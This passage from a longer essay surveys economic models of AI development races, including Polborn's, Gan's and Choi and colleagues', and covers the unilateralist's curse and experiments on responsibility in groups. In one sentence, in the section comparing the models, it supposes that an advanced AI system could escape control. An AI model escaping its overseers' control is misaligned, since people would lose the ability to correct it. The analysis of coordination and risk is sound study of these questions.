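p = 1 / [1 + N²(1 + π/N) / ((N − 1)απ)]

For π = 0.1 and α = 3, the formula gives a risk of 6.7% with two builders, 2.6% with ten and 0.03% with 1,000. But it rules out only gains from loosening slightly, and a builder can still gain by loosening a lot. If ten builders have settled at 2.6% and one doubles its looseness, the risk rises to 5.2%, which raises that builder's expected loss by 0.026. Its chance of winning if all goes well rises from 10% to 47%, which adds about 0.035 to its expected prize. The builder therefore gains by doubling its looseness, so 2.6% is not an equilibrium.

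Polborn's full equilibrium condition covers jumps of every size, and applying it gives higher figures when there are many builders.

| Builders | α = 3, small steps only | α = 3, all jumps | α = 30, small steps only | α = 30, all jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 42% | 42% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 0.03% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 19% |

Two is still the worst number of builders in these examples. Polborn argues that this holds whenever the gain from winning is no greater than the loss from a catastrophe. When the contest is sharp, however, adding builders beyond two helps much less than the formula implies.

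These percentages all describe the best equilibrium, the one with the lowest risk at which the builders could settle. For any number of builders, there is also an equilibrium in which everyone removes every restraint, because a builder that held back alone would lose the contest without preventing anything. Polborn follows the economist Jack Hirshleifer in treating the best equilibrium as the natural outcome, and notes that builders would reach it if they chose one after another. Two builders that watch each other closely might reach it too. With 1,000 builders, if one loosens its restraints by mistake, the other 999 have a reason to do the same.

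The builder that values winning most also determines the lowest risk at which the whole group can settle. Suppose nine of ten builders have π = 0.1 and the tenth has π = 0.5. With α = 3, that lowest risk is about 13%, compared with 3.4% when all ten have π = 0.1. A larger group is more likely to include such a builder. Polborn's result therefore supports welcoming a third or fourth rival only if the newcomer is no more reckless than the existing builders.

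### When rivals divide the same resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry devotes more of it to speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and its arrival is more likely to be catastrophic.

They also identify a critical number of firms above which the expected value of reaching AGI, for the firm that does so, changes from positive to negative. Firms race even above that number. In an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explained that because other firms are racing and a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, the firm may as well try to win.

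Suppose, for example, that a successful AGI is worth 1 to the winning firm and a catastrophe costs every firm 9. Reaching AGI then has a negative expected value once the risk of catastrophe exceeds 10%. If that risk rises with the number of firms, the critical number of firms is the one at which the risk passes 10%.

Now suppose that six equal firms run a 12% risk between them. Even for the winner, AGI is worth 0.88 × 1 − 0.12 × 9 = −0.2, so all six would be better off if nobody reached it. But the replacement argument still applies. If one firm drops out and the others carry on as before, it still faces the expected loss of 1.08, and it gives up a one in six chance of a prize worth 0.88, or about 0.15. Dropping out would benefit the firm only if it cut the total risk by more than about 1.6 percentage points.

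The effect of extra resources also depends on whether the number of firms is above the critical number. Giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI. According to Dziuda, it may also improve safety when there are few firms, because they can then put more into both safety and capability. Above the critical number, extra resources make AGI more dangerous when it arrives. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded industry and increase it in a concentrated one.

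### How much of the danger comes from competition?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) assumes instead that each new laboratory brings its own computing power. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. If it uses a smaller share, its models improve more slowly, and safety researchers have more time to learn before each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them stand to gain.

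Gan calculates how much safety a laboratory demands before it will accept one more month of delay. The month must lower the accumulated hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)w

Here N is the number of laboratories and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures their impatience. The sensitivity κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves a laboratory's odds of winning, and w is the prize's share of everything the laboratories have at stake. For three laboratories, Gan sets r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and w = 0.5, so the demand is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If one rule set the pace for all three, no laboratory could gain on another, and together they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25%.

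| Laboratories | Reduction in hazard demanded for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

In these calculations, the number of laboratories does not change how dangerous the industry as a whole is at a given pace, so the differences between the racing cases come entirely from incentives. Gan also tries a version in which each new laboratory adds its own danger. The pressure on each laboratory then peaks when there are three and eases after that, because the prize becomes a smaller part of what is at stake. Total risk still rises with every laboratory added, up to the five that Gan tested, so it can grow even while each builder becomes more careful.

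The laboratories hurry for two reasons. They are competing for the prize, and each of the three counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, because the rest falls on the other two. Gan removes each reason in turn.

| | Each counts a third of the danger it adds | Each counts all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed improves the odds of winning | 75% | 33% |
| Speed does not affect the odds | 12% | 6% |

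Removing the contest first lowers the risk by 63 of the 69 points between the worst and best cases, or 91% of the gap. Removing it second, after laboratories already count all the danger, lowers the risk from 33% to 6%, or 39% of the gap. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effects. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to every advantage of speed, including better odds of winning. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for about 65% of the gap. If the danger at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and the uncounted danger accounts for the larger share.

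These figures are illustrative. The 75% risk and the 18-month race come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that three racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research, as the scenario assumes. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be for laboratories that understand the danger to race that fast, but it cannot test whether competition causes them to race. If the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, the model cannot show the required strength either, because no value of κ makes a 50% share an equilibrium.

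Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down when one firm makes a believable commitment to safety. In Gan's main example, if one laboratory slows to the pace a common rule would set, the other two cut their capability research only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for all three would achieve. Rivals can also speed up in response to a small slowdown if the prize is small compared with what every survivor would keep anyway.

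Openness can speed up a race or slow it down, depending on what is shared. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams take more risk when they know how capable their rivals are, while Gan finds that laboratories slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule if each publishes every capability finding at once. A leader who knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry, but no laboratory can gain a lead when all findings are shared. Real publication would have a weaker effect, since companies release findings late and keep some private.

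### When a firm would rather let its rival go first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each launch an AI product now, or test it and launch later. An unsafe product does harm only once, because the firm then withdraws it. Companies build AI systems in similar ways, so the two products may share flaws, and one firm's launch can reveal whether the other's product is safe.

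Suppose there is a 58% chance that both products are unsafe, and that otherwise both are safe. A safe product earns 100 in each of two periods if it is the only one on the market, and an unsafe one costs its maker 100. Firms that launch together share the market and any liability equally. A firm that launches a safe product first keeps a larger share after its rival arrives. The table shows what one firm can expect in four cases. Testing detects all unsafe products in the first three cases and 80% of them in the last.

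| | First firm keeps 90% | Keeps 80% | Keeps 60% | Keeps 60%, weaker test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 10.6 |
| It launches, the rival waits | 21.8 | 17.6 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Both launch now | 13.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| It waits, the rival launches | 4.2 | 8.4 | 16.8 | 16.8 |

If the first firm to launch keeps 90% of the market, each firm does better by launching now, whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both firms launch and earn 13 each when they could have earned 21 each by waiting. At 80%, the firms are in an assurance game, where each does better by waiting if the other waits and by launching if the other launches. At 60%, both wait.

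With the weaker test, both firms still wait, but they would earn more if both launched. Each prefers to let the other take the risk, because it would learn from the other's launch whether its own product is safe. Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry", meaning too little to maximize the firms' joint profits, though the public may be better off if they wait. When a disaster would do society great harm, they find that neither firm should launch early unless the later benefits count for much more than the present.

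When firms use similar technology, a rival's launch is more informative, which encourages waiting. But it is also more likely that both products are safe and will compete, which makes an early lead more valuable and encourages racing. In the general model, if the product has a 60% chance of being unsafe and a disaster costs the firm as much as one period's profit, racing is the main problem when the leader keeps more than 75% of the market. Below that share, the main problem is too much waiting. If the chance of the product being unsafe exceeds about 73%, no firm launches early, whether or not they coordinate.

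A firm can learn from a rival's failure only if it survives that failure, so the chance to learn would not slow down firms building a technology whose danger is a single catastrophe that kills everyone. The analysis also covers only two firms. With more firms, each might have more reason to wait because it could watch more launches, but it might also lose more of the market by waiting.

### Which model fits a given case

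The models produce different results mainly because they use different assumptions about who can cause the disaster, how valuable a lead is, and what happens to resources when a rival joins.

| Model | Whose carelessness matters | What being ahead brings | Resources | More rivals mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner's | The whole prize | Not in the model | More risk, with one exception |
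| Polborn | The loosest builder's | A better chance or a larger share | Not in the model | Less risk beyond two, at best |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The winner's | A better chance | One pool for the industry | More risk |
| Gan | Everyone's | Better odds | Each newcomer brings its own | More total risk |
| Choi and colleagues | Each firm's own | A larger share | Not in the model | Two firms only: a race or a delay |

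To choose between the models, it helps to ask what would happen if the builder in last place had an accident. If little would happen because the winner has already determined the outcome, the first model is the best guide. If the accident would kill everyone, the choice between Polborn's model and Gan's depends on whether the builders face one unknown danger or many separate ones.

The feared ignition of the atmosphere was a single shared risk, so it fits Polborn's model. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens are closer to Gan's version, in which the risks are separate. If two laboratories each have a 4% chance of a disastrous leak, the chance of at least one leak is 7.8%. With ten laboratories, each more careful and with only a 1% chance, it is 9.6%.

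Different models could fit advanced AI at different stages. A company releasing a product it can withdraw is in the situation Choi and colleagues describe. If several companies have systems of similar strength and any one of those systems could escape control, the danger resembles that in Polborn's or Gan's model. Armstrong and colleagues' model fits best if the first sufficiently powerful system could stop all the others.

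Resources are harder to classify. Advanced chips and experienced researchers are scarce in the short run, so a new company takes some of them from its rivals. Over several years, investors can pay for more of both. A newcomer might therefore split the existing supply at first and increase it later. Anyone who uses these models to argue for more or fewer AI companies should say whether they mean the short run or the long run.

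### Is AI development a race at all?

Most of these models assume that builders gain by being ahead. Katja Grace, who surveyed more than 550 AI researchers in 2022, disputed the comparison with an arms race in a 2023 TIME article. She argued that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of this one may be the AI, so a builder could lose by rushing. Grace compares the builders to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but a person may be tempted to sprint because someone clumsier might sprint too.

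*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that, for powerful states in particular, racing increases the risk of catastrophe, including through nuclear instability, and makes opponents more likely to race. The paper is responding to supporters of racing, who treat it as a prisoner's dilemma. It also doubts that the winner could completely dominate the losers. If coming second is tolerable, the prize is smaller than those supporters assume.

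The doubt about domination weakens Armstrong and colleagues' model most, because in that model the laboratory with the highest score wins everything. The later models require only a modest advantage. With Gan's value of κ, a laboratory a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. Choi and colleagues give several reasons why an early lead in AI may last. Users supply data that improve the product and find it hard to switch, and a laboratory with better internal models can develop the next ones faster. Choi and colleagues also cite work suggesting that the advantage from data can be weak, for instance when rivals can get the same data.

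Weakening the advantage, even without removing it, greatly reduces the danger. Halving κ lowers the risk in Gan's example from 75% to 49%. In Polborn's model with two builders, reducing α from 30 to 3 lowers the risk from 42% to 6.7%. Evidence from the critics that leads are short or bring little power would therefore suggest that builders have less reason to cut corners, even if AI development is still a race.

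Grace's thin-ice argument does not depend on how long leads last. If sprinting is likely to break the ice, a builder should walk if the others do too, even if whoever arrives first would get all the riches. This is the assurance game. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have publicly put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, which reaches the post's threshold for mutual restraint if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. Gan reports a similar pattern in a model of two firms by Fudenberg and Koh, in which a low risk sustains a perpetual race and a high risk rules it out.

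When the risk is very low, builders may have no reason to agree to hold back. The same post points out that if the gain from winning is larger than the loss from losing, two evenly matched builders would both rather race than both hold back. The thin-ice argument therefore persuades only builders that believe the risk is high.

It also works only on those that care mainly about the ice. Grace observes that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people but can matter a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame or money. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, e may be close to zero for the public and much higher inside the companies. The people who decide the pace of AI development could then be in a race, even though most of those who share the risk gain little from one company beating another.

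Grace adds that talking about AI as an arms race encourages those people to act as if it were one. The table of launch decisions shows how this could happen. When the first firm keeps 80% of the market, both firms prefer to wait and will do so if they trust each other. If each becomes convinced that its rival is about to launch, both launch, and their expected earnings fall from 21 to 13, although neither the technology nor the market has changed.

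## The chance that at least one builder misjudges the danger

Because of the unilateralist's curse, developers can build a harmful technology even when none of them is racing or selfish. Suppose several laboratories each make their own judgment about a technology and build it only if they think it would do the world more good than harm.

If each laboratory has a 5% chance of wrongly judging the technology worthwhile, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all n judge correctly is 0.95^n. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore 1 − 0.95^n. That is 23% for five laboratories, 64% for twenty and 99% for a hundred, even though each is as careful as a lone builder would be.

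Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, compare this risk with the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting little harm. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. In another example, the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced together how the hydrogen bomb works and published it in 1979. Probably four governments already knew the secret, and each had decided to keep it. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong.

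### How the most optimistic estimate decides

In the model, the technology has a true value V, which is negative if it is harmful. No builder knows V. Each builder estimates it with an independent random error and builds if the estimate is above zero. The errors are as likely to be too low as too high, so no builder is biased. But one estimate above zero is enough for the technology to be built, so the outcome depends only on the highest estimate. Let F(x) be the chance that an error is below x. If the technology is harmful, a single builder builds it with probability 1 − F(−V), and at least one of N builders does so with probability 1 − F(−V)^N.

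Suppose the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and V = −1. A builder goes wrong if its error is above 1, which has a 16% chance. With five builders, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.84^5, or 58%. The table gives the same calculation for more harmful technologies.

| Builders | V = −1 | V = −2 | V = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
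| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% | 2.7% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 90% | 13% |

The effect is therefore strongest when the harm is small compared with the usual error. Even one of five builders will rarely overlook a harm three standard deviations below zero, but at least one will often misjudge a closer case. A very harmful technology is still likely to get built if people understand it badly, because their errors are then large too. If the standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, the chance that at least one of five builders goes ahead at V = −1 rises from 58% to 84%. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, expects wide disagreement about rare disasters in particular, because there is little data and the answer depends on which model someone uses.

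Opinions about the danger of AI differ enough that at least one of several builders could well misjudge it. A lone builder that would lose ten times as much in a catastrophe as it would gain from building should abstain if it puts the risk above 10%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% of whom saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. If five such builders were each run by a researcher picked at random, the chance that all five would abstain would be at most about 4%. Real AI companies are probably even less likely to abstain, because people who think the technology too dangerous tend not to start companies to build it. The survey doesn't establish which researchers are right. If the true risk is below 10%, the builders that go ahead are not making a mistake by this standard.

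### When builders make the same mistake

The calculations so far assume that each builder's errors are independent of the others'. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that real parties probably have overlapping information. AI researchers read the same papers and run similar tests, so if one misses a danger, others may miss it too.

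We can see how much this matters by splitting each error into a part that all builders share and a part specific to each builder. The table holds V at −1 and the total standard deviation at 1, so a single builder always has a 16% chance of misjudging the danger.

| Builders | Nothing shared | Half the variance shared | Everything shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 16% |
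| 20 | 97% | 65% | 16% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 84% | 16% |

If builders share all their errors, having a hundred of them instead of one doesn't raise the chance that at least one misjudges the danger. If they share half the variance of their errors, most of the increase from adding builders remains. Shared errors also make disagreement less useful as a warning, because the builders may all be wrong together. A majority vote among a very large number of builders would almost never approve a technology with V = −1 if their errors were independent, but would approve one about 8% of the time if half the variance were shared.

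### Three ways to correct for it

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". A party that cares about the common good and could act alone should become less willing to do so, to the point where the group as a whole no longer acts too often. They suggest three ways of following this principle.

The most obvious remedy is for the builders to talk to each other. If five builders with independent errors pool their estimates and act on the average, the chance that they build a technology with V = −1 falls from 58% to 1.3%. But builders may not know who the others are, and sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous, as with the recipe for a pathogen. People may also still disagree after sharing everything. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down the arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found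 that optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current technology, but disagree about how fast it will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. Evidence could in principle settle such questions, but in an earlier project, small groups of opposing experts barely converged after months of structured discussion.

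A builder that cannot consult the others can still correct its own estimate of the technology's value. Its choice matters only if nobody else builds, so it should make that estimate assuming nobody else will. If the others have studied the technology and turned it down, their refusal is evidence against building it.

Suppose that technologies of this kind have values spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that each builder's error has the same spread. A technology's expected value is then half the builder's estimate, because on average half of the estimate's distance from zero is error. A lone builder can still go ahead on any estimate above zero. Now suppose there are two builders, each of whom builds only if their estimate is above 0.54, and one has an estimate of exactly 0.54. Taken alone, that estimate implies an expected value of 0.27. But this builder's choice matters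 only if the other doesn't build, which means the other's estimate was below 0.54. That lowers the expected value by another 0.27, to zero, so with two builders, 0.54 is the point above which building is worthwhile.

With four builders, the threshold is 1. If all four apply it, the chance that at least one builds a technology with V = −1 falls from 50% to 9%. They also become more likely to pass up a good technology. At V = +1, the chance that at least one builds it falls from almost 100% to 94%.

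Nobody has to enforce this rule if the builders share the same aims. Armstrong (2012) proved in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* that when identical parties all adopt the best rule available to them, the result is an equilibrium, meaning that no party can do better by changing its rule alone. The harder problem is that a builder has to estimate how many others have considered the technology, how good their information was and why they held back. Their reasons matter because a laboratory that abstained when it ran out of money provides no evidence about the danger.

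The remaining approach is to let the group decide while each member keeps its own opinion. Even an arbitrary rule helps. If only the tallest of five people may decide, the chance of a mistake at V = −1 falls to 16%, the same as for one person. A majority vote lowers it to 3%. Where a vote is impractical, each party can ask itself whether a majority would approve. Bostrom and colleagues also recommend following existing laws and customs that prevent one party from acting alone. However, national laws do not solve the problem between countries, since the country with the most favorable view of a technology is the most likely to permit it.

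In 1974, a large group of biologists in the United States collectively decided to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

The result of any such vote depends on who takes part. If only those able to build can vote, this excludes people who never acquired the ability because they thought building was a bad idea, as well as nearly everyone the technology might harm. Builders that intend to respect the result also have good reason to exclude any builder that will go ahead regardless.

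### Would sensible builders fall into the trap?

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that the alarming figures apply to builders that take their own estimates at face value. The post reworks an example in which scientists separately decide whether to publish a discovery about a dangerous virus. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad, and each scientist's impression is right 75% of the time. If 15 scientists each publish whenever their impression is favourable, then in cases where publication is harmful, at least one of them publishes 99% of the time.

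One scientist's choice to publish matters only if the other 14 all had unfavourable impressions, in which case publishing is almost certainly a mistake. But if everyone reasons this way and stays silent whatever their impression, nobody can infer anything from the others' silence, and each scientist should trust a favourable impression again. The post finds an equilibrium in between, where a scientist with a favourable impression publishes about 15% of the time. A harmful paper then appears about 43% of the time and a beneficial one 82% of the time.

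In this equilibrium, the chance of a harmful paper stays at a little over 40% as more scientists are added, so more scientists do not always make a mistake certain. The standard of proof matters more than the number of scientists. If they want to be 70% sure before publishing, instead of 50%, a harmful paper appears only 12% of the time, but a beneficial one appears only 33% of the time. A majority vote among the 15 has a 1.7% chance of a mistake, which is far better than the scientists do under either standard when they reason carefully but decide separately.

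### When deference does harm

Following the group can also silence people who are right. Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most officials with access to the papers presumably opposed a leak, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed an imagined vote among them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a wider electorate, including the public, might have approved. The 2013 version also discusses Galileo, whom the principle might have required to obey the Catholic Church.

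*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that history contains many more such cases, including Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, and that a general rule of deference would add to the strong pressure people already face to conform. The post accepts that weapons technology calls for caution, but says people widely understand its harms and well-meaning individuals are at most a minor cause of them.

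These examples are limited as evidence, because people remember the lone dissenters who turned out to be right better than those who failed. In several cases the dissenters and their opponents also had different aims, as a commenter on the post notes of Galileo and Ellsberg, whereas the model concerns parties that want the same thing. Even so, Bostrom and colleagues concede that acting alone may have done more good than harm overall, perhaps because it offset too much respect for authority. For a builder, the important difference is between expressing a dissenting view and acting on it. A laboratory that thinks everyone else is too worried can publish its reasons without building anything, unless publishing them would itself spread the danger.

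Giving every builder a veto would lead to too little building instead of too much. If five countries must all approve a technology with V = +1, each has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, and the chance that at least one vetoes it is 58%. Bostrom and colleagues give the vetoes of the United Nations Security Council as a possible example, though national interest explains some of them.

Existing institutions may already correct much of the problem. In a 2016 reply, Armstrong doubted that a single city would start cooling the planet over the world's objections, because countries settle such matters through long negotiations that also force them to compare their estimates. A researcher who finds a promising but possibly unsafe drug molecule should usually pass it on, since later trials are meant to catch the danger. Armstrong thinks extra caution matters most for rare disasters, poorly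 regulated fields and new technologies, and in 2016 he placed future AI in all three groups.

### Do builders disagree, or do they feel compelled?

When a company builds something that others consider too dangerous, it may think they are wrong, or it may agree with them but build anyway because it expects a rival to. In the comments on Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), Matthew Barnett argues for the first explanation. The people running AI laboratories would die in a catastrophe like everyone else, so Barnett considers the apparent race "epistemic, not game-theoretic", meaning that laboratories disagree about how large the risk is and how much economic growth is worth. Gan's model shows, however, that a race is possible even when the competitors share the danger. Barnett may still be right that different estimates explain much of what companies do.

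The two explanations predict different behaviour.

| What to look for | The builder thinks the danger is small | The builder sees the danger but feels compelled |
|---|---|---|
| Its estimate of the risk | Low enough that it would build even if alone | High enough that it would abstain if alone |
| A binding rule that slows everyone equally | Opposes it | Supports it |
| Slowing down alone | Refuses | Refuses if the cost is high |
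| A rival stops, or falls far behind | Carries on | Slows down |
| Convincing new evidence of danger | Slows down | Carries on unless its rivals slow too |

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed, all within nine hours. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. A builder that feels compelled to keep building would say the same. His argument implies that a larger lead should produce a larger slowdown, which outsiders can check.

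David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that refusing would show they were seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies. But a company may refuse to slow down alone whether its support for regulation is sincere or self-serving, so a refusal would not show which it is. Sacks is right that such support can be self-serving, since a leader may welcome a rule that preserves its lead. Support is more convincing when the rule would hurt the leader at least as much as its followers.

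Steps that companies take alone also provide some evidence of what they believe about the danger. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Anthropic committed itself to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, whatever its rivals did, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The proposed limits on the pace of development depended on cooperation with other companies and governments. We would expect this pattern if companies were willing to accept modest disadvantages alone but not to lose their position. The commitments on access are weak evidence, because letting outside evaluators in need not slow a company down much.

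Both causes can operate at once. In the same comments, Carl Shulman observes that a government facing foreign competition would need to be much more convinced of the danger than one without rivals before it restrained its own companies. Better evidence of the danger might persuade such a government to slow down, as might a credible promise from its rival to do the same.

A builder may go ahead because it underestimates the danger or because it fears a rival, and mistaking one cause for the other can waste effort or do harm. A builder that thinks the technology is safe has little reason to stop just because rivals promise to hold back; it needs tests whose results it would accept. A builder that already fears the technology has less use for further warnings, which may make it hurry if it trusts its rival's safety less than its own. Tan also calls this reaction to a rival the unilateralist's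 curse, but the effect that Bostrom and colleagues describe comes from underestimating the danger and needs no rival.

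## What experiments show about responsibility and risk-taking in groups

If the argument from replacement influences people, they should be more willing to do harm when they expect someone else to do it anyway. Economists have tested this prediction in experiments with small sums of money and real consequences.

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly undergraduates, a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy young mouse. Of these, 124 decided alone, each about one mouse. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Each group member who chose the money received €10, but if even one member chose it, all eight mice died. Members chose at the same time, without knowing the others' choices. The mice were surplus animals that laboratories would otherwise have killed, but participants learned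 this only afterwards.

People in groups were more likely to take the money (58.6%) than people deciding alone (46.0%). If being in a group made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

All the groups' mice died, compared with 46% of the mice whose fate one person decided. This difference exaggerates the change in behaviour. If eight people each have a 46% chance of taking the money, at least one will take it in more than 99% of groups. Nearly all the extra deaths therefore come from the rule that one person taking the money is enough to kill the group's mice, as in the unilateralist's curse. The share of people who took the money rose less, from 46.0% alone to 58.6% in groups, and this rise is the evidence that people hold back less when their choice may not be decisive.

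Falk and colleagues explain the choice with the same calculation as a builder's, except that the loss is the moral weight a person gives the deaths. Someone who cares only about results and puts the chance of being decisive at 50% takes the €10 unless the deaths would trouble them more than losing €20.

Right after choosing, group members estimated the chance that all seven others had spared the mice. Those who gave lower estimates were more likely to have taken the money, with a rank correlation of −0.54. Some may have given a low estimate to excuse the choice they had already made. To check for this in a later experiment, Falk and colleagues asked 87 outsiders to make the same kind of estimate, and the outsiders' average was close to the participants'. This counts against a general bias towards low estimates, but the averages could still match if people who took the money guessed too low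 and people who refused it guessed too high.

### Doing it again, and going second

The later experiment replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. Each person could keep €10 or give the charity €15. In groups of eight, if even one member kept the money, the charity lost the group's entire €120 donation. Some groups chose simultaneously, while in others members took turns and could see how many earlier members had kept the money. The researchers then ran an unannounced second round.

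| Decision | People | Took the money, first round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mouse, alone | 124 | 46.0% | Not played |
| Eight mice, group of eight | 128 | 58.6% | Not played |
| Donation, alone | 121 | 39.7% | Less than one point higher |
| Donation, group of eight, all at once | 120 | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| Donation, group of eight, in turn | 240 | 72.1% | 86.3% |

The donation experiment reproduced the main result with a larger gap. The second round suggests that some of the restraint in groups depended on people overestimating the chance that everyone else would donate. Based on first-round choices, the chance that seven others would all donate was about 0.2%, and almost everyone thought it was higher. After learning that their group had lost its donation, more people took the money. People who decided alone had no such mistake to correct, and their behaviour barely changed.

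When members took turns, 43% of those who went first took the money, close to the figure for people deciding alone. After one member had destroyed the donation, about 95% of those who followed took the money too, compared with only about a third of those who could still save it. Builders whose risks are separate are in a different position, because they would still have something to protect after one of them went ahead. By the second round, 77% of those who went first took the money, so experience weakened restraint even before anyone else in the round had taken it.

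A minority refused the money regardless of what they expected others to do. Among people who thought their choice had no chance of deciding the outcome, about 18% still spared the mice, and 3 of 17 still chose to donate. They behaved like a builder that refuses to take part in a harm it cannot prevent.

The mouse experiment changed the number of mice as well as the number of people deciding, since people in groups decided about eight mice and people alone decided about one. If eight deaths trouble people more than one, the experiment understates the effect of not being decisive. Falk and colleagues estimate that only 8.9% of people deciding alone would have killed eight mice for €10. But the estimate assumes that how much people mind the deaths is unrelated to what they expect of others, and people who would never take the money may also expect others to refuse it.

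### Does a moral norm stop people using the excuse?

In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) tested when people use the argument from replacement, which they call the "replacement excuse". In a 2017 version of the paper, they reported that when no social norm existed, people were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place, but that people did not use this excuse when a norm classed the selfish act as immoral. In the 2023 version, they say more cautiously that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

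In a later experiment, people recognised a norm but did not follow it. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, set up markets in which each trade earned the traders money but cancelled a donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. Each person could trade one unit in the first market and three in a scaled-up version. In both, a trader who held back could reduce the total amount of trade. In a third market, any trader could serve the whole market alone, so others could make any trade that one person refused.

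In the third market, where participants could be replaced, 83% tried to make trades that earned them tiny sums and destroyed much larger donations. In the single-unit market 16% did so, and in the three-unit market 32%. Yet participants considered trading about equally inappropriate in all three. In a separate question, 841 of 1,022 people said it was socially inappropriate to take €1 for oneself instead of giving €1.50 to UNICEF.

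Ziegler and colleagues tested whether the third market did more harm simply because its least scrupulous members could trade as much as they liked. They ran a similar market made up only of people with close to average moral preferences, who knew that the others were like them. Just as many trades took place. In another version, the researchers showed traders selected results from earlier sessions. Traders who were led to expect more activity from others traded more themselves. This is stronger evidence than the correlation in the mouse experiment, because the researchers changed people's expectations and then watched what they did.

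It is less certain that markets in general weaken morals. In a 2013 experiment by Falk and Szech, 45.9% of people deciding alone killed a mouse for €10, compared with 75.9% in a market. Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Özdemir later found that the difference disappeared when people deciding alone also made the choice repeatedly. Ziegler and colleagues controlled for repetition and still found a partial effect in ordinary single-unit markets, and the much larger effect when anyone could replace anyone else.

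AI companies may be closer to the third market than to the first two. A company can serve a rival's former customers with the same model, as long as it has enough computing power. So a company that declines to sell a dangerous capability may not reduce the total amount sold, even if everyone in the industry disapproves of selling it.

### When the least careful person sets the result for everyone

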